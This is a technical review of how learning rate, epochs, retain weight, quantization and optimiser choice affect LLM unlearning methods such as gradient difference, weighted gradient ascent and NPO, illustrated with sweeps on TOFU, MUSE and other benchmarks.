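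This is decent evidence that well-separated data widen the range, but the two tasks differ in other ways. The arithmetic model had 300 million parameters. Gradient difference ran for up to 100 steps with batches of 4 examples on the language task, and for only 10 steps with batches of 40 on arithmetic. The scores also differ. Loss can change gradually while accuracy jumps, because an answer counts as wrong as soon as another becomes slightly more likely. The different step counts also affect the learning rate summed over all steps. At a constant rate, this sum was 10⁻³ for the weakest language run, about 12 times the sum at which multiplication collapsed. Korean might therefore have a sharp threshold too, at a rate below the lowest one tried.

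The learning rate can still matter when the data are well separated. RMU used the same English and Korean text, and its English loss rose from 5.46 to 9.85 over the same range of rates. It ran for up to 500 steps, five times as many as gradient difference, which may account for part of the increase.

### Epoch curves

TOFU is a harder case because its forget and retain sets contain the same kinds of questions about the same kinds of invented authors. In *DP2Unlearning*, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) tracked four standard methods epoch by epoch on forget05, with a learning rate of 5·10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16. They trained Phi-1.5B, a small Microsoft model, for five epochs and Llama-2-7B for three, and required a forget quality of at least 0.05.

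Only gradient difference on Phi reached the threshold, and only at epoch 3, with a forget quality of 0.194 and a model utility of 0.365. By epoch 5, forget quality had fallen to about 0.000000002 and utility to 0.198. Forget quality is a p-value, which exaggerates differences, but the distance from the retain-only model that it implies also roughly tripled, from about 0.11 to 0.32. Utility before unlearning was 0.541, so epoch 3 kept only about two thirds of it. No epoch would pass if the method also had to keep 80% of its original utility.

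Al Mahmud and colleagues conclude that these methods are "ineffective by design", but a single learning rate is weak support for that conclusion. On forget05, one epoch is about 12 updates. At 5·10⁻⁵, the learning rate summed over those updates is about the same as over the entire default forget10 run, so the paper's checkpoints are very far apart.

A comparison in the same paper suggests how much the settings matter. On forget01 with Llama-2-7B, the paper's own run of gradient difference destroyed the model, ending with a utility of zero and a forget quality of 0.27. On TOFU's public leaderboard, the same method has a utility of 0.61 and a forget quality of 0.007. The leaderboard run presumably used the benchmark's lower default learning rate, and it seems to have unlearned too little. Neither result fairly represents gradient difference, and a workable setting may lie between them.

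The paper's proposed method is much less sensitive to exactly when training stops. It returns to a saved model that was trained on the data only in a form altered or restricted to protect privacy, and fine-tunes that model on the retain set. Because this stage has no forget loss, more training brings the model closer to the retain-only model. On Phi, forget quality rose from 0.33 after two epochs to above 0.92 after five, and utility also rose.

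Wei and colleagues studied the number of epochs using real facts from YAGO3-10, a large database. They unlearned 200 facts from each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and wrote the facts either as plain sentences or as questions with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They measured utility as the share of the model's answers about 2,000 neighbouring facts that stayed the same. They picked the last epoch at which this share was above 0.8, or the epoch with the highest share if none passed.

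The chosen epoch ranged from 1 to 10 at the same learning rate, and changing only the wording of the facts could produce that whole range. For gradient ascent with LoRA on Llama, the chosen epoch was 10 when the facts were written as sentences and 1 when they were written as questions. The sentence run had still not unlearned enough after ten epochs, with a removal score of 0.11. The learning rate was probably too low for sentences and too high for questions.

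The question runs also show how quickly a model can leave the working range. There were 20 of them, covering five methods, two models, and full or LoRA training. Eight never passed the threshold, even after the first epoch. Another seven passed after the first epoch and failed at every later one. In the LoRA run on Llama, for example, 99.6% of neighbouring answers were unchanged after epoch 1, and by epoch 2 the share had fallen to 80% or below. An epoch of 200 facts in batches of 8 is only 25 updates. The best stopping point may well have been somewhere among those updates, but the run saved no model there. (The paper limits two other methods to five epochs and yet lists chosen epochs of up to ten for them, so those entries are less reliable.)

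These runs also show the limits of the summed rate. Full training of Llama by gradient ascent disrupted most neighbouring answers within one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a summed rate of 2.5·10⁻⁵. That sum is less than a twentieth of the default forget10 run's, and the TOFU team found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ barely changed the weights. The small updates probably did so much damage because every forget question had the same answer, "Yes", so they all pushed the model away from the same word. A broad test may miss this kind of damage, since accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability, was 0.633 before and after.

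### When a low rate is undone by rounding

Choosing the lowest learning rate that forgets enough reduces these risks, but the forgetting may disappear when someone compresses the model. Developers often round weights to 4 bits to save memory, which leaves only 16 possible values for each weight within a group. If the weights in a group run from −0.06 to 0.06, the values are 0.008 apart. A change of 6·10⁻⁴, about the most that a default TOFU run makes, moves a weight into a different rounding interval only about 7.5% of the time, so the other 92.5% of weights round to the same value as in the original model. This makes it plausible that rounding restores the knowledge, but doesn't prove it, because the few weights that do cross a boundary jump by 0.008.

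In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Zhang and colleagues (2024) for the observation that a higher learning rate makes unlearning more robust to rounding. Their own experiments vary the optimiser instead. They ran NPO on both halves of MUSE with four optimisers, then rounded the resulting models to 4 bits. The optimisers were Sophia, which also uses information about the curvature of the loss; ordinary Adam; Adam with gradients compressed to 8 bits; and one that keeps only the sign of each update.

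Before rounding, all four models had similar scores. After rounding, the models trained with Sophia and Adam recovered more of the forget set than those trained with compressed gradients, and the one trained with Sophia recovered the most. The unlearned models also became better at questions about retained material, although rounding made the original model worse at them. This is good evidence that rounding had partly reversed the unlearning, including its side effects.

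Lang and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that an optimiser that works with coarse gradients should settle in regions where small disturbances to the weights do little harm. The difference could also come partly from how far the weights move. A sign update changes every weight by the full learning rate, while an ordinary Adam update is usually smaller, so sign updates can move the weights further at the same learning rate. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the optimisers at matched distances from the original model.

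They also tested an optimiser that uses no gradients at all. It shifts the weights slightly in random directions, measures how the loss changes, and estimates a direction from that. Unlearning with it was weaker at first but held up much better against both rounding and relearning. Alternating it with Adam gave better initial results. On forget10 with Llama-2-7B, NPO had these scores, all out of 100:

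| Model | Probability of forget answers | ROUGE on forget answers | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| before unlearning | 99.0 | 99.8 | 63.2 |
| retain-only model | 14.8 | 39.9 | 61.3 |
| Adam | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| no gradients | 30.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| alternating | 0.0 | 1.8 | 61.5 |

The alternating optimiser kept eight more points of utility than Adam. Lang and colleagues count low forget scores as success, and by that standard the alternating optimiser is the best of the three. But both it and Adam over-unlearned compared with the retain-only model. The gradient-free optimiser came closest to that model on the forget set but lost the most utility.

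Changing the optimiser also adds settings, such as the number of steps in each phase of the alternating version. On the Harry Potter books, switching phases every 5, 20 or 100 steps made little difference, but unequal phases did worse than equal ones. A learning rate tuned for Adam may be wrong for any of the alternatives, so a fair comparison would retune it for each one. If the finished model will run at 4 bits, the working range of learning rates should also be based on scores measured after rounding. That may rule out the low rates that look safest at full precision.

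### What checkpoints can replace

Saving the model at regular intervals makes it possible to compare several training lengths from a single run, with little extra compute. Yang and colleagues report that, for Llama-3.2-1B, a gradient-difference run took 10.45 minutes, a full evaluation 2.67 minutes and a check of extraction strength alone 0.05 minutes. Checking extraction strength at ten checkpoints therefore adds half a minute. Running the full evaluation on all ten would take longer than two more training runs, so it makes sense to check extraction strength first and fully evaluate only the most promising checkpoints.

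Checkpoints should be saved at set numbers of updates, because an epoch can range from two updates on forget01 to 25 in the experiments on YAGO3-10. They should also come from a run with a constant learning rate, because a checkpoint from a run with a decaying rate is a poor guide to how a shorter run would end. For example, if the rate falls linearly to zero over ten epochs, the summed rate by the end of epoch 3 equals 2.55 epochs at the full rate. A three-epoch run with its own linear decline to zero would reach only 1.5, so the summed rate at the checkpoint is 1.7 times as high.

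Picking the best checkpoint also counts as tuning. If a comparison reports one method's best result from ten epochs but another's result from only the final epoch, the first method has had more tuning, even if both were trained once. Checkpoints from the same run are closely related, so choosing among ten of them gives less advantage than choosing among ten separate runs, but it still favours lucky results.

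A single run cannot replace a sweep over learning rates. In the arithmetic experiment, the run at 8·10⁻⁶ kept an accuracy of 0.815 on addition and subtraction, while the run at 2·10⁻⁵ ended at 0.183. Assuming a constant rate, the faster run's learning rates would have summed to 8·10⁻⁵ after four of its ten steps, which is the slower run's total. If only this sum mattered, a checkpoint of the faster run at step four would have kept about the same accuracy as the slower run. An adaptive optimiser does not guarantee that, and Lee, Foote and colleagues list only the scores before and after each run, so their results cannot confirm it.

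## Gradient ascent, gradient difference and the weight on retained data

Gradient ascent and gradient difference account for many of the collapses described so far. Both use a forget loss that has no minimum, so the outcome depends on when training stops and how strongly the retain loss counteracts the forget loss.

Written out, the loss for gradient ascent is

L_GA(θ) = E_f[log p(y | x; θ)]

and the loss for gradient difference is

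L_GD(θ) = γ · E_f[log p(y | x; θ)] − α · E_r[log p(y | x; θ)]

Here x is a question, y is its correct answer, and E_f and E_r are averages over the forget and retain sets. Setting α to 0 gives plain gradient ascent.

### A loss with no lower bound

To predict a token, the model computes a score z_j (a logit) for every token j in its vocabulary, and converts the scores to probabilities with p_j = exp(z_j) / Σₖ exp(z_k). If y is the correct token, then log p_y = z_y − log Σₖ exp(z_k). Differentiating gives

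∂ log p_y / ∂z_y = 1 − p_y

∂ log p_y / ∂z_j = −p_j for every other token j

Gradient ascent lowers the correct token's logit with a gradient of size 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to that token. The gradient is small at the start, when p_y is high. It is 0.01 when p_y is 0.99, grows to 0.5 when p_y is 0.5, and approaches 1 as p_y falls to zero. Ordinary training has the same gradient with the opposite sign, but it moves p_y towards 1, where the gradient vanishes, so it slows down as it succeeds.

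The loss also has no lower bound. Once p_y is small, lowering the correct token's logit by one unit lowers log p_y by almost exactly one, whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Wang, Han and colleagues found that, on TOFU's forget05 split with Llama-2-7B, the loss kept falling after extraction strength on the forget set had reached zero, which happened early in training. After five epochs, gradient ascent had also reduced extraction strength on retained data to 0.0003 or less for both models and all three splits they tested. Stopping the same runs earlier could have made their results look much better.

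*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly different explanation. It writes the gradient of log p as (1/p) · ∇p and attributes the collapse to the factor 1/p, which passed 10¹⁷ around step 30 of a run of about 60 steps. This is a little misleading, because ∇p contains a factor of p that cancels 1/p, and the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit never exceeds 1. A value of 10¹⁷ shows how unlikely some tokens had become, but not how large the updates were. The collapse happens because the gradient stays near its maximum when there is nothing useful left to remove.

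### What the two weights control

As explained earlier, only the ratio α/γ has much effect with Adam or AdamW. A grid that tries 1, 2 and 4 for both weights has nine configurations but only five different ratios, so four of its runs nearly duplicate others.

For pure gradient ascent, there is no second loss to compare with, and γ does almost nothing. If γ multiplies every gradient by s, Adam's update becomes

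η · s·m / (s·√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m and v are Adam's running averages of the gradients and their squares, and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Apart from ε, s cancels. To make gradient ascent weaker, one must lower the learning rate or take fewer steps.

There are three exceptions:

- Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds a limit, and it acts before Adam. A larger γ pushes more steps over the limit, which reduces the influence of the late, large gradients on Adam's averages relative to the early ones.
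- Weight decay matters if the optimiser adds it to the gradient as a penalty, because a larger γ then makes the penalty relatively smaller. AdamW applies the decay separately, so γ has no such effect there.
- The ε term matters only when gradients are tiny. A gradient of total length 1, spread evenly over seven billion weights, is about 10⁻⁵ per weight, a thousand times larger than ε.

The effect of the retain weight α changes during unlearning. A well-trained model already predicts the retain examples almost perfectly, so their gradient is small at first and grows only as the model gets worse at them. The retain loss therefore does more to limit damage once it has begun than to prevent it.

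### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights and γ = 1. The forget loss falls fastest in the direction (3, 0), and the retain loss falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). These directions conflict because their dot product is negative (−3). Plain gradient descent moves in the direction (3, 0) + α · (−1, 1). Each loss falls at a rate given by the dot product of this combined direction with the loss's own direction.

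| α | Direction of the step | Progress on forgetting | Progress on retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | (−2, 5) | −6 | 7 |

At α = 1 the step damages retained knowledge, and at α = 5 the model relearns the forget set. Both losses improve only when α is between 1.5 and 3, a twofold range.

The largest α that works is 1/cos²φ times the smallest, where φ is the angle between the two directions. This ratio is 2 at 135 degrees, the angle in the example, and about 33 at 100 degrees. A wide range of α should therefore work when the forget and retain data share little, which fits the contrast between the Korean and arithmetic experiments.

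The range can also move during a run. If the forget gradient doubles to (6, 0), as it might while p_y falls, the range moves to between 3 and 6. Now α = 2 damages retained knowledge, although it was a good choice a few steps earlier. Growth in the retain gradient partly offsets this, but no fixed α is sure to suit the whole run. (Some newer methods adjust the balance automatically.)

Adam's first update moves every weight by the full learning rate, so α = 1 and α = 2 would both start by moving the model in the direction (1, 1).

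### The G-effect

Wang, Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of dot product to examine real runs. Their G-effect, short for gradient effect, at step t is

G-effect = ∇R(D; θ_t) · ∇L(D_f; θ_t)

where L is the unlearning objective and R is the prediction loss on a dataset D. Training moves against ∇L, so a negative G-effect means that the step makes the model worse on D. It should be strongly negative on the forget set, and zero or positive on retained data. In the worked example, the forget loss alone has a G-effect of −9 on the forget set and −3 on retained data.

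For gradient ascent on forget05 with Llama-2-7B, the G-effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000, and it fell similarly on retained data. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20 (about an epoch and a half), the effect on the forget set could be larger than the harm to retained data. The layers nearest the input, apart from the embedding layer, had much larger G-effects than the middle and deep layers.

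These numbers are more useful for locating damage than for measuring its size. For gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set is minus the squared length of the gradient, so a value of −350,000 corresponds to a length of about 590. The paper's default settings clip gradients to a length of 1, and AdamW then rescales them. If the analysed run used those defaults, its updates grew far less than the G-effect did. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent with small steps.

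Wang, Zhou and colleagues also measured the G-effect of three retain losses, with NPO as the forget loss. Both the prediction loss and the KL penalty protected retained data, the KL penalty more strongly. Matching the original activations, as RMU does, gave unstable results. They recommend the KL penalty as a default, but they added each retain loss without a weight of its own, and a higher α might make up for a weaker retain loss.

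### Sweeps of the retain weight

Wang, Han and colleagues tried eight values of α for gradient difference. Each run lasted five epochs with a batch size of 16, and they scored retention on 400 examples that the run did not use. Before scoring, they averaged the weights of the unlearned and original models, using as much of the unlearned model as possible while aiming to keep 90% of the original extraction strength on retained data (95% for the smaller Phi-1.5). This makes the forgetting scores easier to compare, because retention is roughly equal.

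The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B. Each cell lists extraction strength on the forget set, then on retained data. The row for α = 0 is gradient ascent.

| α | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before unlearning | 0.804 / 0.828 | 0.774 / 0.828 | 0.831 / 0.828 |
| 0 | 0.133 / 0.754 | 0.703 / 0.778 | 0.492 / 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.087 / 0.803 | 0.436 / 0.779 | 0.293 / 0.763 |
| 2 | 0.029 / 0.747 | 0.339 / 0.743 | 0.098 / 0.777 |
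| 4 | 0.024 / 0.766 | 0.090 / 0.749 | 0.318 / 0.730 |
| 7 | 0.104 / 0.718 | 0.209 / 0.782 | 0.393 / 0.773 |
| 10 | 0.178 / 0.749 | 0.453 / 0.745 | 0.277 / 0.763 |
| 20 | 0.345 / 0.742 | 0.560 / 0.737 | 0.291 / 0.739 |
| 50 | 0.568 / 0.742 | 0.700 / 0.750 | 0.728 / 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.733 / 0.793 | 0.745 / 0.747 | 0.779 / 0.742 |

Very low and very high values of α both give poor results. With a low α, the model unlearns too much, and calibration has to restore much of the original model, including some of its knowledge of the forget set. With α at 50 or 100, the model hardly forgets anything.

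The range of α that works is moderately wide for rough removal and very narrow for thorough removal. If a run must remove at least half of the original extraction strength on the forget set, every α from 1 to 20 passes on forget01 and forget10, but only 2, 4 and 7 pass on forget05. If extraction strength must be at most 0.10, the values that pass are 1, 2 and 4 on forget01, only 4 on forget05, and only 2 on forget10, so no value passes on all three splits. Wang, Han and colleagues recommend α = 2, which seems a reasonable compromise but leaves an extraction strength of 0.339 on forget05.

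The table may understate how sensitive the method itself is, because calibration can repair a run that forgot too much but not one that forgot too little. The paper has no uncalibrated sweep of gradient difference. With a KL penalty, the uncalibrated Llama-2-7B runs scored only 0.17 to 0.27 on retained data, compared with 0.83 before unlearning, so calibration was repairing a lot of damage. Developers can also calibrate their models, since averaging weights needs no further training. Setting α slightly too low is therefore easier to fix than setting it much too high.

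Some of the variation in the table is probably noise. On forget10, the score rises from 0.098 to 0.393 as α goes from 2 to 7, then falls to 0.277 at α = 10. Scores are even more erratic in a sweep of batch size with the KL penalty, where batch sizes of 8, 12 and 16 gave 0.095, 0.059 and 0.518 on forget05. The exact best value of α is therefore unreliable, but α = 50 and α = 100 clearly fail on all three splits.

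Results on paraphrased questions and answers add to the doubt. On forget01, α = 4 had the best score on the original wording but scored 0.324 on paraphrases, not far below the 0.400 before unlearning. α = 1 and α = 7 scored zero on the same paraphrases. The researchers seem to have calibrated separately for paraphrases. At α = 4 the score on retained data exactly matched the original model's, so calibration may have undone most of the unlearning in that run.

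On Phi-1.5, no value of α halved the original extraction strength on any split. The best scores were 0.345, 0.338 and 0.468, compared with 0.597, 0.562 and 0.530 before unlearning. These runs used a single learning rate, 2·10⁻⁵, and a joint sweep of α and the learning rate might find a working range.

The form of the retain loss changes which values of α work. With a KL penalty on Llama-2-7B, the best α was 20 on forget01 and 10 on the other two splits. Even α = 100 partly worked, with forget scores of 0.072, 0.397 and 0.413, compared with at least 0.733 for the prediction loss. This is probably because the gradient of the KL penalty is exactly zero in the original model, so only the forget loss affects the first step, however large α is. The prediction loss already has a small gradient at the first step, which can outweigh that of the forget loss when multiplied by 100.

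With α tuned separately for each method and split, the KL penalty scored 0.012, 0.095 and 0.279, and the prediction loss scored 0.024, 0.090 and 0.098. These scores give little support for preferring the KL penalty when both are tuned.

### Damping the forget gradient

A retain loss works against the forget gradient from outside. Another option is to shrink the forget gradient itself once a token has become unlikely. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang, Zhou and colleagues proposed, multiplies each token's loss by a power of its current probability:

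w = p^q

where the exponent q is a new setting. (The papers write α or β for q.) With q = 0, this is ordinary gradient ascent. If the optimiser treats w as a fixed number at each step, the push on the correct token's logit becomes p^q · (1 − p), which vanishes as p falls to zero. NPO also damps the forget gradient, but it weights whole answers instead of single tokens.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, added a second factor. Their method, SatImp, uses

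w = p^q₁ · (1 − p)^q₂

with q₁ = 5 and q₂ = 1 on TOFU. The first factor reduces the weight of tokens that the model has already unlearned. The second favours tokens that were less predictable, which tend to carry the facts. To check the link between facts and predictability, they labelled the important tokens in TOFU's answers by hand, and found that these tokens usually had lower probabilities than the rest of the sentence.

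The table shows the push on a correct token under each scheme.

| Probability of the token | Gradient ascent | WGA, q = 1 | WGA, q = 5 | SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

With q = 5, WGA almost stops lowering a token's probability by the time it falls to 0.1, so the run comes close to ending on its own. It could also stop too early. A token with a probability of 0.3 may no longer be the model's first choice, so the answer can count as gone under extraction strength even though a user who samples several answers could still see it.

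The exponent q also changes the balance with the retain loss. WGA's strongest push with q = 5 is about 0.07, compared with almost 1 for gradient ascent. Raising q at a fixed α therefore acts partly like raising α/γ, and a sweep over q alone can't separate the two effects.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested ten values of q with a KL penalty and the same kind of calibration. These are the forget scores for Llama-2-7B at eight of those values, with retained scores between 0.70 and 0.79.

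| q | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.568 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.431 | 0.523 |
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.379 | 0.536 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.383 | 0.165 |
| 4 | 0.074 | 0.148 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.129 |
| 7 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.032 |

Every q from 2 to 10 removes at least half of the original extraction strength on all three splits, and the sweep ends before the method fails. The working range therefore spans at least a factor of five, compared with 3.5 for α in gradient difference. The advantage is clearer on Phi-1.5, where every q of 2 or more brought the forget score on forget10 down to 0.14 or less, while gradient difference never got below 0.46. This is fairly good evidence that damping makes gradient ascent easier to tune, although the two sweeps used different retain losses.

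The sweep also shows that the G-effect curves, though they helped to explain why damping works, were a poor guide to how much damping to use. Wang, Zhou and colleagues concluded from the curves that relatively small exponents were preferable and that even 0.1 brought a notable improvement. In the sweep, however, 0.1 was among the worst values, and they chose 5 or 7 for their final comparison.

Without calibration, WGA still causes damage that some metrics don't detect. On forget05 with Llama-2-7B, it reduced extraction strength on retained data from 0.83 to 0.47, but model utility rose slightly, from 0.635 to 0.644. If runs had to keep at least 80% of the original score, this one would pass on model utility but fail on extraction strength.

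SatImp's second exponent seems to add little. SatImp scored higher than WGA on retained data, by 0.005 to 0.043, in all six combinations of model and TOFU split that the SatImp paper reports, but it also left a higher forget score in five of them. A slightly larger α could have a similar effect. The second factor also weakens the forget gradient, which peaks at about 0.015 under SatImp, less than a quarter of its peak under WGA. The paper also swept a single exponent, on either p or 1 − p, and larger values improved retention and weakened removal in both cases.

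Both methods look worse if the goal is to match the retain-only model. On forget05 with Llama-2-7B, forget quality was about 10⁻⁷ for WGA and 10⁻¹⁷ for SatImp, while the original model scored 10⁻¹⁴. SatImp therefore made the model's answers easier to tell apart from the retain-only model's than they were before unlearning. The SatImp paper describes forget quality as a poor measure of unlearning, but over-unlearning would probably produce values like these.

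Wang, Han and colleagues softened the forget loss more simply, by dividing the logits by a temperature before computing the loss. They recommend this as a default, but on Llama-2-7B a temperature of 2 clearly helped only on forget10, where the forget score fell from 0.279 to 0.073. The retained score also fell, from 0.777 to 0.685, so part of the gain came from looser calibration.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from TOFU, with two fairly old models and invented authors. The SatImp paper also tested WMDP, apparently without a retain loss, and damping did not prevent a collapse there. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 0.65 to 0.25, which is chance level with four options, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 0.59 to 0.30 with WGA and 0.32 with SatImp, not far above the 0.25 with gradient ascent. A year later, *UnlearningSoup*, which has the same lead author, Puning Yang, listed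 both WGA and SatImp among methods that remain highly sensitive to their settings.

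## Preference-based methods: NPO, SimNPO and their relatives

Preference methods weaken the forget gradient for each answer as a whole, whereas weighted gradient ascent does so for each token. They are based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. An unlearning run has an answer to avoid but no obvious better one, so *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO; Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) drops the better answer from the DPO loss.

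### The NPO loss and its gradient weight

Let r be the current probability of the forget answer divided by its probability before unlearning. The NPO loss is

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E_f[log(1 + r^β)]

At the start r = 1, and it falls as the model unlearns. To find the gradient, write r^β as exp(β · log r) and differentiate the loss on one answer with respect to log r. The result is

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

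Since log r differs from log p(y | x; θ) only by a constant, the gradient of the full loss is E_f[w · ∇log p(y | x; θ)]. Gradient ascent has the same gradient with w fixed at 1, so β affects the gradient only through w.

As β approaches 0, r^β approaches 1 for every r, so w approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For small β, the loss on one answer is roughly log r + (β/4) · (log r)² plus a constant, which is gradient ascent with a mild penalty for moving r far from 1. A larger β makes w fall sooner. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, the NPO loss can't go below zero.

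If log r has reached −20 for a 20-token answer, a typical token has fallen to 37% of its original probability. The weight is then about 0.54 at β = 0.05, 0.24 at β = 0.1 and 0.00009 at β = 0.5. NPO's gradient is therefore still about half the size of gradient ascent's at the lowest β, but almost zero at the highest.

### Why β and the learning rate need joint tuning

A simple model shows how much extra training the smaller weights require. Take a single answer and plain gradient descent with small steps, and assume that ∇log p keeps a constant length. Choose units in which gradient ascent lowers log r by 1 per unit of training. To reach log r = −u, NPO needs

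½ · [u + (exp(βu) − 1)/β]

units. The table applies this to two distances.

| Method | w at −20 | Training to reach −10 | Training to reach −20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 1 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| NPO, β = 0.05 | 0.54 | 11.5 | 27 | 2.4 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.24 | 13.6 | 42 | 3.1 |
| NPO, β = 0.5 | 0.00009 | 152 | 22,035 | 145 |

In this model, reaching −10 in a fixed number of steps requires a learning rate 13 times higher at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.05. The OpenUnlearning grid pairs these values of β with learning rates that span only a factor of five, so its runs at β = 0.5 may forget less partly because none of the rates is high enough. These numbers are approximate under Adam, because its estimate of gradient size lags behind the gradients.

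A high β gives no protection in the first few updates, because the weight w starts at 1 for any β. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, measured the weights on TOFU's forget05 split and found that most were close to 1 during the first epoch and that utility fell sharply in the early epochs. If the learning rate is too high at that stage, raising β won't help much, but a lower rate or a longer warm-up might.

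In a toy classification task, Zhang and colleagues used a grid search to choose NPO's β and learning rate, and both were higher when the forget and retain inputs overlapped. They chose β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.005 when the inputs had separate centres, and β = 10 and a rate of 0.05 when the inputs overlapped completely. Gradient ascent needed learning rates 10 and 500 times lower than NPO's, respectively, to stay stable throughout the 2,000-step run.

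### What the divergence theorem promises

Zhang and colleagues also proved that NPO moves away from the original model much more slowly than gradient ascent. After t steps at learning rate η on n forget examples, the distance grows in proportion to

- ηt for gradient ascent
- log(1 + C · ηt/n) for NPO, where C is a constant that depends on β

The distance here is the change in the model's scores on the forget examples. The proof covers two-class logistic regression trained by plain gradient descent on the forget loss alone. It assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, that the inputs and starting weights have bounded length, and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so unlearning one example hardly affects another. For NPO, it also requires a learning rate of at most 1.

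These assumptions are far from the setting of a language model that has to forget 20 questions about each author. More importantly, the theorem doesn't include retained data, so it doesn't limit how much unlearning can damage performance on that data. NPO's distance from the initial model also keeps growing, though slowly, so training has no natural stopping point.

The theorem gives some reason to expect NPO to work over a wider range of training lengths and learning rates than gradient ascent, as the last column of the table illustrates. If forgetting is sufficient once log r reaches −10 and damage becomes unacceptable at −20, gradient ascent works over a twofold range of training, and NPO with β = 0.5 works over a 145-fold range. But at β = 0.05 the range is only 2.4-fold, hardly wider than for gradient ascent. If damage becomes unacceptable at −8, before forgetting is sufficient, there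 is no working range, however slowly the model diverges. The theorem also doesn't establish how wide the working range of β is.

### Sweeps of β and the retain weight

The NPO paper sweeps β only on the toy task, from 0.01 to 1. As β fell, the trade-off between forgetting and retention approached that of gradient ascent, as expected because NPO reduces to gradient ascent as β approaches 0.

Wang and colleagues swept β over ten values on TOFU, with a KL penalty as the retain loss, α = 1 and the same calibration as in their gradient difference runs. The table shows extraction strength on the forget set for Llama-2-7B at five of those values.

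| β | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before unlearning | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.547 | 0.582 |
| 0.5 | 0.251 | 0.497 | 0.631 |
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.520 | 0.629 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.581 | 0.638 |
| 7 | 0.294 | 0.530 | 0.539 |

On forget01, a smaller β removes more, and β = 0.05 does best with 0.126. On the larger splits, β makes little visible difference, and every value leaves more than half of the original extraction strength. This is only weak evidence that NPO is insensitive to β, because when every run in a sweep fails, we learn little about which values would work in a better configuration.

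The noise is also large. The configuration β = 0.5, α = 1 appears in both this sweep and the next one, and it scores 0.497 on forget05 in one and 0.606 in the other. That difference is larger than the range of the forget05 column above.

With β fixed at 0.5, the same researchers then varied α.

| α | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.606 | 0.614 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.606 | 0.496 |
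| 4 | 0.294 | 0.618 | 0.448 |
| 7 | 0.294 | 0.476 | 0.439 |
| 10 | 0.254 | 0.476 | 0.321 |
| 20 | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 |
| 50 | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.344 |
| 100 | 0.257 | 0.102 | 0.386 |

α clearly matters here. If a run must remove at least half of the original extraction strength, α = 20, 50 and 100 pass on all three splits, and the sweep ends before the method fails. The score of 0.138 on forget01 looks better than it should, because that run kept only 75% of the original score on retained data, not the intended 90%. Wang and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 and α = 20, although Zhang and colleagues had suggested α = 1.

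NPO with a KL penalty has a working range of at least a factor of five, compared with 3.5 for gradient difference. On this evidence, the wider range comes mostly from the form of the retain loss, because gradient ascent with the same KL penalty passes the same test at α = 10, 20 and 50, also a factor of five. NPO's gradient weight may extend the range further at the top, but the sweep stops too early to show by how much.

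Results on Phi-1.5 favour NPO only on the smallest split, forget01. There, NPO reduced extraction strength from 0.597 to 0.181 or less at every β and α tested, while gradient difference stayed at 0.345 or above at every α. On the two larger splits, no NPO configuration reduced extraction strength by half or more.

The search may have missed better settings because it fixed β first, at an α too low for any β to succeed on the larger splits. The two sweeps cover 17 of the 80 combinations of ten β values and eight α values. These runs did not test a small β at α = 20, which might do well because the larger α would counteract the stronger forget gradient.

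Zhang and colleagues found a much lower best α on forget10 when they used the prediction loss on retain examples. As they raised α from 0 to 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, model utility rose at every step, while forget quality improved up to α = 2 and then dropped at 5. They attribute the improvement to the retain loss preserving the wording and structure of answers while NPO removes the particular facts, which is close to how a retain-only model behaves. This would not improve extraction strength scores in the same way, so the differences in metric and retain loss may each explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues.

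The best α also depends on how much the model has to forget. When the forget set was half of TOFU, NPO with the default α scored about 0.001 on forget quality. Raising α to 5 took the score above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. When the forget set was 90% of TOFU, an α of 12 worked.

### SimNPO: no reference model, and a different scale for β

NPO's weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, which can be a poor guide to how much the model still knows. Suppose two answers both have a probability of 0.001 now, but one started at 0.9 and the other at 0.01. With β = 0.5, the weight w is 0.06 for the first and 0.48 for the second. NPO therefore gives about seven times as much weight to the answer that the model barely knew before unlearning.

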